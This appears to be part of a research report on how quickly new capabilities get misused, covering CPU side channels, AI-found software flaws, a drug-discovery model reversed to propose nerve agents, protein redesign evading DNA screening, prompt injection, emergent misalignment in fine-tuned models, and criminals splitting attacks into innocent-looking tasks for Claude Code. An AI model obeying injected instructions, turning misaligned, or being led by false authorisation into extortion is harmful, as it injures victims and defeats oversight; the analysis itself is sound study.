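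Horn had reported his findings before Fogh's post appeared, so he did not rely on it. The Graz discovery was less independent. Fogh had pitched the idea to two of the three researchers nine months earlier, and the team had noticed companies working unusually hard to get a defensive patch into Linux and concluded that they must be hiding a much bigger attack. Attackers could have drawn the same conclusion, because Linux developers work in public. The rediscovery is therefore good evidence that the flaws had become easy to find by 2017, but weaker evidence that the companies could not have kept them secret longer by being more discreet.

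No attack that used either flaw against real victims seems to have come to light. This is only mildly reassuring, because a program that times its own memory reads does not crash anything or change any files, so a victim would have little reason to investigate.

### Fixes and further variants

The main fix for Meltdown was already available. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that developers had designed it, under the name KAISER, to stop attackers from learning the kernel's layout. It removes nearly all of the kernel from the memory that an ordinary program can address, so Meltdown can't read it. Operating systems had kept the kernel there so that the processor could switch to it quickly. The fix therefore slows each switch, and programs that often call the kernel slow down the most.

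KAISER does not protect against Spectre. Kocher and colleagues thought that makeshift countermeasures would help on some processors but that a sound solution required new designs. Owners would have to buy new processors to get such a design, and Security Boulevard's *Specter of Spectre is Back, in New Micro-Op Cache Vuln* (2021) quotes an analyst's estimate that a completely new one takes at least three to four years.

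Once researchers knew where to look, they found more such attacks. By November 2018 one team had found seven by working through the possibilities systematically (Schneier on Security, *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, 2018). *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) used the store buffer, a component nobody had examined for such leaks, to read data that the kernel had recently written. A 2021 variant used the micro-op cache, where the processor stores decoded instructions. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich published two more, Branch Privilege Injection and VMScape. These variants leak data, as the originals did, although Bruce Schneier had predicted in 2018 that later flaws would be worse and would let attackers alter or delete data.

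### A language model as the searcher

Anthropic's search for old software flaws needed much less human expertise than the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, which took specialists years of work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, describes giving the model a program's source code and a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain serious flaws. The model read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws and wrote a report. Another copy then assessed whether the reported flaw was real and important.

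| Software | Age of flaw | What it allows | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | A remote attacker can crash the machine | 1,000 runs for under $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | A stranger on the internet can take control of some file servers | Several hours |
| FFmpeg, a video library | 16 years | A crafted video can corrupt a few bytes of memory | Several hundred runs for about $10,000, which also found other flaws |

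The FFmpeg flaw shows that a clean test record can be weak evidence of safety, although Anthropic considered this flaw hard to exploit. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. These tools feed a program random files and watch for crashes, but the flaw appears only when one video frame contains 65,536 separate slices, and real videos use only a handful.

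Carlini and colleagues claimed to have found thousands more high-severity and critical flaws, but outsiders could not check most of them. Anthropic withheld the details because the people who maintain the software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let readers confirm later that the reports existed in April. Professional contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

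Later reviews were less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on the programme that gives the model to companies for defence, covers 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes 27 published flaws, of which the model had rated eight critical, and only one of those eight ratings held up. One flaw that the model had rated critical required a privileged internal credential, and the software's maintainers rated it low. Maintainers' ratings are probably better than the contractors', because maintainers know how people set up their software, which is hard to tell from source code. However, 27 flaws is a small sample.

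### Independent tests and doubts

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, in May a newer version finished that attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten.

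The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The tests also measure skill at attacking networks much more than skill at finding old flaws in source code. They confirm that the model is skilled, but they do not show how many of Anthropic's thousands of findings matter.

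Some critics argue that the discoveries were less original than they looked. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that the faulty FreeBSD code came from an older program, and that MIT had fixed its own version in 2007. FreeBSD imported the unfixed code the following year. If the MIT fix was in the model's training data, as the critic believes, the model may have recognised the flaw instead of working it out. This weakens Carlini and colleagues' argument that a newly found flaw must be a genuine discovery. But it does little to reduce the danger, because the fix had been public for almost two decades and nobody had applied it to FreeBSD.

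A stronger doubt is that earlier models, given the same budget, might have found many of the flaws that Mythos found. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing a working attack that uses it. The evidence for a leap in writing attacks is good, and Epoch AI puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is unclear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search.

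The record of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, supports this view, since more searching mattered more there than the choice of model. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted one and gave it the lowest severity. He told Elektroniktidningen, in *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, that the hype around the model was mainly marketing, but that all modern AI models were good at this work. Other AI tools had already helped clear two or three hundred bugs from curl. He predicted that people would now run even more AI on curl to prove him wrong. A community search followed, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that it led to fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. None was serious, but Mythos Preview had apparently missed them all.

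In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust figures without details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it also benefits commercially from the impression the figures make, so the number of patches is a better guide than the number of candidate flaws.

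### The burden on maintainers

Anthropic keeps a public count of its findings in open-source software. Help Net Security reports the May figures, and Anthropic's (2026) dashboard shows the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
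| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites an estimate that in the spring Anthropic reported about 25 verified flaws a day while maintainers repaired about 1.5. From May to November, Anthropic reported about 21 a day and maintainers repaired about 3.2, so repairs have sped up but remain far behind reports.

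"Verified" was also an overstatement. Anthropic says that 1,129 of the flaws it had reported by May went to maintainers without independent checks, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unfiltered findings. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 had gone out without such checks. Some reports may therefore have gone unpatched because they were wrong or not worth acting on. Other patches are missing from the count because maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. In September, the security company VulnCheck counted 245 findings as withdrawn and 202 as fixed.

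Curl used to pay for reports of flaws, but AI tools led to a flood of invented ones, with functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. Stenberg ended the payments on 1 February 2026. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, he dates the start of what he calls "high quality chaos" to about March. The newer reports are mostly accurate, so he can no longer dismiss them at a glance, and they take longer to handle. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk from October, he put the work at hours to days per issue, though the fix itself is usually quick.

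Many accurate reports still describe minor problems. Of 45 findings from a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects, 41 pointed to something real in curl, but Stenberg called their severity trivial and considered leaving the programme. He also receives duplicates because several people run the same tools on the same code. Such rediscovery also occurred in 2017, but it now happens much faster, and attackers with similar tools can presumably find the same flaws.

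Smaller projects have fewer people to fix flaws. Radare2, a program for analysing software, has over a million lines of code and a single maintainer, who works on it as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the maintainer, who writes as pancake, says he received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in one email and found no false positives. He had already fixed everything an OpenAI security programme had found earlier in the year. At two hours per report, the new batch would take him about 19 weeks full-time, while the project's rules call for fixing and disclosing known flaws within 24 hours.

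Other companies have tried to do more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This spares maintainers much of the sorting, but someone still has to write and test each fix.

Publishing a patch creates a risk because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview select 40 known Linux flaws, and it wrote working attacks for more than half of them. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that attacks on some recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows cost about $2,000 each. Companies commonly test an ordinary patch for two to six weeks before installing it, much longer than an attacker now needs to write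 an attack.

### Cost and time per flaw

Nobody has published what resources it took to find Spectre and Meltdown. The final steps required few, since Horn worked alone and the Graz team needed only a weekend, but they relied on about twelve years of research by many groups. Fogh worked on the problem in the evenings for months and got a negative result.

The OpenBSD search cost under $20,000 in computing. If "several dozen" findings means 36, each cost at most about $560, but if only the most serious flaw counts, that one finding cost nearly $20,000. Carlini and colleagues note that the successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who built the system and checked the results. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports a faster search, in which the security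 company Chainguard, by its own account, used Mythos to confirm more than a dozen flaws in one project in six hours, or under half an hour per flaw.

Repairing flaws now takes more work than finding them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in Firefox, which pancake describes as about two months of work for over 100 developers. If those developers did nothing else, each flaw took roughly three weeks of one developer's time. The true figure is presumably much lower, but it would still exceed the time a search takes.

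Spectre and Meltdown, however, revealed a new class of attack, which other researchers then spent years exploring. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but said it had not uncovered any entirely new class of vulnerability. Finding another flaw of a familiar kind now costs much less, but these figures are weak evidence of what it would cost to find a new class of attack like Spectre.

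## Drug-discovery models turned towards toxic molecules

In 2021 researchers at a small drug company found that the software they used to avoid poisonous drug candidates could propose poisons instead. As with the processor flaws, defenders seem to have tried it first and nobody was hurt. But there was no fault to patch, because a model that recognises toxic molecules is useful for making safe medicines.

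### The experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. Its generative model, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules instead of searching a list of existing ones. Other models score each molecule higher for a predicted effect on the disease and lower for predicted toxicity. Urbina, a scientist at the company, told Chemistry World that screening out toxic molecules on a computer leaves a better set of candidates to start with.

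In 2020 the company was invited to speak at Spiez CONVERGENCE, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Switzerland started this conference series in 2014 to assess how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, as *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains. The organisers wanted a talk on how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI.

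Fabio Urbina and the chief executive, Sean Ekins, reversed MegaSyn's scoring so that it rewarded toxicity, and ran the model overnight on a 2015 Mac. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than VX. Urbina found the similarity to his normal work surreal. The company had previously used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help treat Alzheimer's disease.

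The researchers did not narrow down the list, make any of the molecules or test them. In March 2022 they described the experiment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* with two co-authors, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, but withheld the details of the method.

### Why the makers had not thought of it

The thought of possible misuse "had never previously struck us", according to the article. Even the company's work on Ebola and neurotoxins had not raised the question. Ekins's slides looking back on the episode, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduce the explanation that the staff had spent decades using computers to improve health and had always aimed to avoid harmful molecules. The staff vaguely knew of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals but thought these did not apply to people who worked mainly on computers.

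These reasons describe the makers' intentions and workplace, which have little bearing on what the tool could do. The company's precaution against side effects also enabled the model to identify poisons, so the staff had spent years improving a dangerous ability that they thought of as a safety feature.

According to Chemistry World, the invitation at first left the team "flummoxed", but Ekins and Urbina had the idea quickly once they began to discuss it. They evidently had the knowledge already and lacked only a reason to use it this way. Johnson & Johnson's executives could think of nothing when their chairman asked what might go wrong with a brand like Tylenol, whereas the Swiss organisers asked how somebody could misuse a particular tool. Two cases are weak evidence, but makers may need a question like the organisers', which takes very little effort to ask.

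In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans argues that discoveries like this should not depend on a chance invitation to a conference. He writes that scientists have neither the training nor the incentive to look for misuse, and that official oversight concentrates on a list of known dangers, so new ones are most likely to appear where nobody is checking. He proposes treating all research as dual use. Forge warned that such a broad category would be impossible to regulate, but this objection is weaker against Evans, who mostly wants researchers to consider misuse throughout their work and does not propose licensing all of it.

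*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), the fullest criticism of the experiment, argues that the discovery was obvious because almost anyone who has designed drugs on a computer knows that a program for reducing toxicity can also increase it. Von Csefalvay may well be right, in which case the latency to the first idea is short and impossible to date. But people can know that something is possible without considering who might want to do it. The company's staff were specialists too, and they had never considered the reversal as a security problem.

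### Whether the molecules were a real threat

The 40,000 molecules were only predictions. Von Csefalvay pointed out that many drugs that ought to work fail in testing, and he expected virtually all of the molecules to be useless in practice. The best reply is that the list included known chemical weapons, nerve agents that were not in the model's training data, so the model had produced some molecules that really are deadly. But the researchers had steered it towards compounds like VX, which makes this result less impressive, and it does not show what share of the new molecules would be toxic.

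Measuring the molecules' toxicity would have meant making potential chemical weapons. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that once the researchers could show a potential threat, "their obligation was not to push it any further". The researchers therefore had no acceptable way to answer this objection by experiment.

A more serious objection is that designing a poison is the easy part of making a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Von Csefalvay added that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule could be made at a reasonable cost, and that a weapon needs other physical properties besides toxicity. Elana Fertig, a scientist at Johns Hopkins University, replied that generating so many candidates so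 quickly could still speed up the development of weapons. That would be true only if a shortage of candidates held weapon makers back, which was not the case for the German army in 1915, when it used a gas that factories already sold.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, accept that a new toxin is a problem only if somebody can produce and distribute it. They conclude that controls on production probably matter more than controls on AI, and suggest that companies that make chemicals to order could be required to screen their orders. On this view, governments can monitor production even if they cannot control the software.

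Von Csefalvay also saw no need for new nerve agents, because VX is lethal enough and the existing antidotes would work just as well against similar new agents. Some virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* similarly said that people who want to misuse biology already have good options without AI. The First World War supports this view, since armies relied on gases that chemists already knew.

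He conceded that attackers would be interested in an agent that avoided existing controls or detectors, but said that current models did not help with this. His claim was about the models of 2022 and could become outdated, as the early objections to Young and Yung's work on extortion did.

### Whether to restrict the models

Urbina and his co-authors proposed restricting access to such models, for example by letting people use them only through an online interface that the owner controls. Anderljung and Hazell supported this because an interface can block highly toxic results and record who asked for what. They acknowledged that determined people could train their own models, but thought it was still worth reducing the number of people able to cause harm.

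Von Csefalvay replied that restrictions would hinder ordinary scientists and would not stop anyone with the staff and laboratories to make a chemical weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop.

The disagreement depends largely on who could make the chemicals. Restricting the model achieves little if only governments and well-funded groups can make them, because those groups can build their own model. The restrictions become much more valuable if production becomes easy enough for people who could not build a model. On the evidence from 2022, the experiment shows that software needs few resources to suggest dangerous molecules, but it is weak evidence that anyone is closer to having a weapon.

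### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Some makers of AI tools for designing proteins began to think about misuse without such a surprise. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024) reports that in January 2024 the researchers David Baker and George Church proposed storing the DNA sequences of artificial proteins for use in screening.

Screening is possible because laboratories often buy their DNA from companies. Cells make proteins by following instructions in DNA, so a researcher who has designed a protein on a computer can order the matching DNA. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous proteins and pathogens. But AI can "paraphrase" a protein, as researchers at Microsoft call it, by redesigning it so that its sequence looks very different while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays much the same.

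Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether screening software could detect redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They used open-source tools to design the variants on a computer, over 75,000 of them according to heise online's *Study*, and submitted them to four commercial screening systems. The systems could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences and missed thousands of them, though nobody knew how many of these proteins would work.

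The researchers handled the gap much as security researchers handle a zero-day, working in confidence with the people who could fix it before they published. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on study co-author Eric Horvitz's website, lists a Microsoft technical report on the problem by Wittmann and Horvitz, dated 27 October 2023. The paper appeared in *Science* almost two years later, on 2 October 2025, after the team had developed and deployed patches with the companies. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study, explains that the team concentrated on DNA companies because DNA synthesis is the point at which a digital design becomes physical instructions for making a protein.

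### How far the repair went

The patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work, but the patched tools did not catch everything. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported a harder test that cut the redesigned sequences into short pieces. Two of the four patched tools still detected the pieces reliably. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

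This is encouraging, but the test used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already recognised when whole, so it does not show how many whole sequences still get through. Several authors also work for companies that make or use screening tools, though they reported the two weaker results.

Wittmann and colleagues also cite a laboratory study that made redesigned versions of harmless proteins. It found evidence that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software while keeping it functional. Because the proteins were harmless, the researchers could test predictions in the laboratory, which Urbina and Ekins could not safely do with their molecules. The result also suggests that the original gap was less dangerous than the number of undetected variants implied.

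The repair will probably not last. Wittmann and colleagues expect similarity screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they say no tool that can predict what a sequence does is ready for use. *Beyond sequence similarity*, published in May 2026, argues that such tools are feasible because only a small, constrained part of all possible protein sequences has any function. It recommends starting with toxins, the easiest case. Very short pieces are harder because the same piece may also occur in harmless proteins, so companies would probably need to consider the rest of the order and who the customer is.

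Forecasts of how long current screening will remain adequate also deserve caution. *ADAPT*, a paper from June 2026, notes that in April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences said AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. That September, researchers published the first viable AI-generated genomes, for a virus that infects bacteria. These genomes closely resembled natural ones and existing screening can detect them, so the Academy was arguably still right about design from scratch. But its reassuring statement needed that qualification after only five months.

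Screening began as a voluntary industry standard in 2009, and the US government issued its first guidance in 2010. The two stronger tools in the July 2026 study already met the stricter detection level that a 2024 US framework recommends by October 2026. However, better tools do not help if a company does not screen. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, from February 2026, says that the cost and complexity of regulation have deterred international action, and presents a free automated system so that governments can require screening without putting their companies at a disadvantage. Some customers can also avoid DNA companies by making DNA with their own equipment. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the equipment's makers could also screen their customers,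 as one of several layers of control.

### Two ways of disclosing a hazard

Urbina and his co-authors also took precautions before publishing. According to Ekins, they censored the article themselves, and the Spiez Laboratory, which runs the conference, reviewed and approved it before they submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut further details, he said. Publication took five months, but no group of companies could have installed a fix in that time, so a longer delay would have protected few people. The article also needed publicity because its main purpose was to warn other researchers.

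The work attracted publicity, and the researchers briefed the White House science office, spoke at meetings on arms control and had a call from the FBI. Many people who had never considered it also learned from the publicity that drug-discovery software could be used to look for poisons. Withholding the method gave limited protection, since anyone who understood such models could work out the general idea from a one-sentence summary. Ekins himself later asked of the work, "should it have even happened?" He now recommends weighing the benefits and risks and planning how to share the results before starting such an experiment.

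The protein researchers had an easier problem, because a limited number of companies could repair much of the gap, just as the small number of drug manufacturers had made it practical to seal medicine bottles within months. Keeping the gap secret gave the companies time to act. Even after the repair, Wittmann and colleagues did not publish the data supporting their 2026 study, which they consider an information hazard, or true information that could help someone do harm. Researchers can request access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science in Geneva.

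Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check the results, and a DNA company that was not told about the problem stays exposed without knowing it. Secrecy can also be short-lived. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, recall the dispute over experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between mammals. The restrictions on publishing that work lasted only a few months and ended once the researchers had revised the original article. A delay is therefore most useful when someone can use it to fix the problem, as the DNA companies did.

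## Abilities and misuses of language models found after release

Urbina and Ekins had to reverse their model's scoring before it generated candidate poisons. But people have sometimes found a new ability in a language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, just by wording a question differently.

A language model's latency starts on the day the public can first use it. But developers often replace their models, and a misuse that works on a new model may have been impossible on its predecessor. A short gap between release and misuse can therefore mean either that someone quickly noticed an ability earlier models also had or that the ability was new.

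### One added phrase

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported that a language model did much better on arithmetic problems when "Let's think step by step" was added before the answer. The model was text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a test called MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder test.

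The phrase did not change the model itself. A language model chooses each word based on the text so far, so writing out the steps of a calculation gives it intermediate results to build on. Prompting a model to do this is called chain-of-thought prompting. The results depended heavily on the wording. With "Let's think" alone, the model scored 57.5% on MultiArith, and with "Abrakadabra!" it scored 15.5%. The full phrase did little for small models, and it slightly lowered the score on one test of common sense.

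OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on data up to June 2021, so the model had been public for less than a year when Kojima and colleagues tested it in April and May 2022. But the original GPT-3, which was about two years old, also improved greatly with the phrase. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell had suggested a similar phrase for a simple arithmetic problem, though they did not measure its effect across many tasks. Wei and colleagues had also shown, before Kojima's paper, that large models did much better after seeing a few worked examples.

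Anyone who had tested GPT-3's arithmetic in the ordinary way in 2020 would have badly underestimated it. Better arithmetic is not a dangerous use, but a test for dangerous abilities could underestimate a model in the same way.

### Getting more out of a finished model

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted elicitation methods into five kinds and estimated how much each improved performance, measured as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that a model using the method performs as well as a model trained with five times as much computing but without the method.

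| Kind | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | A program that lets copies of a model divide up a task and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
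| Choosing between solutions | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model and may add an ability, whereas a prompt can only bring out one the model already has. An attacker has no reason to care about this difference, only about the price, which is usually low. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, and some of the methods they studied cost less than 0.01% of a model's training. For GPT-4 that would be under $5,000.

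These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often had only enough data for a lower bound. They also relied on papers that introduced new methods, and researchers seldom publish methods that don't work. Most gains apply to a narrow set of tasks. For example, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than a factor of 3,900 on following instructions but no gain on many other language tests.

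The figures also describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write out their steps without being prompted to, so the phrase that helped GPT-3 so much presumably helps them little. Scaffolding, however, was central to the cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026.

### Prompt injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted an example in which he asked GPT-3 to translate text from English to French. The text included an instruction to ignore the model's directions and write "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

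Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the form's contents to the database separately. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is supposed to process together, as one piece of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea" how to reliably beat prompt injection.

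The security company Preamble had privately reported the problem on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). This first known discovery came about two years after GPT-3's introduction and four months before Goodside rediscovered the problem. By 16 September, within days of the problem becoming public, pranksters had derailed a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3, as Willison (2022) noted.

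The lack of products worth attacking may explain much of the two-year delay. People who trick a model in their own chat window usually harm nobody else. The attack becomes worthwhile when a product feeds strangers' text to a model and can do something more valuable to an attacker than posting on Twitter. The prank on the Twitter bot would fail this report's test of serious harm. An AI browser is a more worrying target, because anyone can plant instructions for it in a web page. OpenAI launched one in October 2025, more than three years after Preamble's report. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) called the lack of detail about prompt injection his biggest complaint about the launch.

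### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a hazard in fine-tuning, which developers had used for years. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes recommended violence or expressed a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

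The rate depended on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate, since choosing questions by their answers inflates the rate.

In the original study, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned control models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither produced the effect. The second control suggested that the insecure code alone was not responsible, and that it mattered whether the assistant seemed to be deceiving the user. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a later study of open-weight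 models found significantly more misalignment after fine-tuning on the educational version than in the original model.

The effect extends well beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) wrote correct and incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Only the incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, for instance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer.

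They then looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that had become stronger after the bad training. One was associated with toxic characters in the model's original training text. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning activated something already in the model rather than teaching it malice from scratch.

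The effect is less consistent in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, only two became misaligned both times. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs they could have avoided it by stopping earlier, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task.

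Small models can also become misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. Wang and colleagues had also found that bad advice had a stronger effect than bad code, so the size threshold may apply mainly to code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to distrust some of the reassuring results. Its experiments produced misalignment and then seemed to remove it with just a few good examples, but this quick recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data and disappeared once the lengths matched. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to repair a model, a result worth checking in the same way.

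The most careful measurements so far come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no effect, which indicates that the effect in the other models is real. Two models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour can still misbehave in quite different ways, so a single percentage describes their behaviour poorly.

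Emergent misalignment is a danger of using fine-tuning as intended rather than a new use for it, so by this report's definition it resembles asbestos more than vehicle ramming. Someone who wanted a malicious model could train one more directly. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a related danger of the same kind. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make that model misaligned. Developers commonly train one model on another's output, and a filter for offensive content would not catch the danger.

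The delay before each of the two findings can be counted from two different dates. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and people found its susceptibility to fine-tuning on insecure code within about a year. But developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3 by 2021, so the delay would be about four years if GPT-3 had the same weakness.

### Extortion and espionage with a coding tool

Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that lets a language model write and run programs on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. He gave the tool a file of standing instructions falsely claiming he was an authorised security tester. Claude Code looked for ways into the networks, extracted passwords and sorted the stolen data.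 It also wrote the ransom notes and analysed the victims' finances to set the demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

Ransomware gangs were already threatening to publish stolen files, but with a product sold for writing software, one person could now do the work of a team.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group built a program that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually and passed them to copies of Claude. Its operators also posed as employees of a security company. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved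 the main steps. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools and wrote code to connect them to the model.

Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

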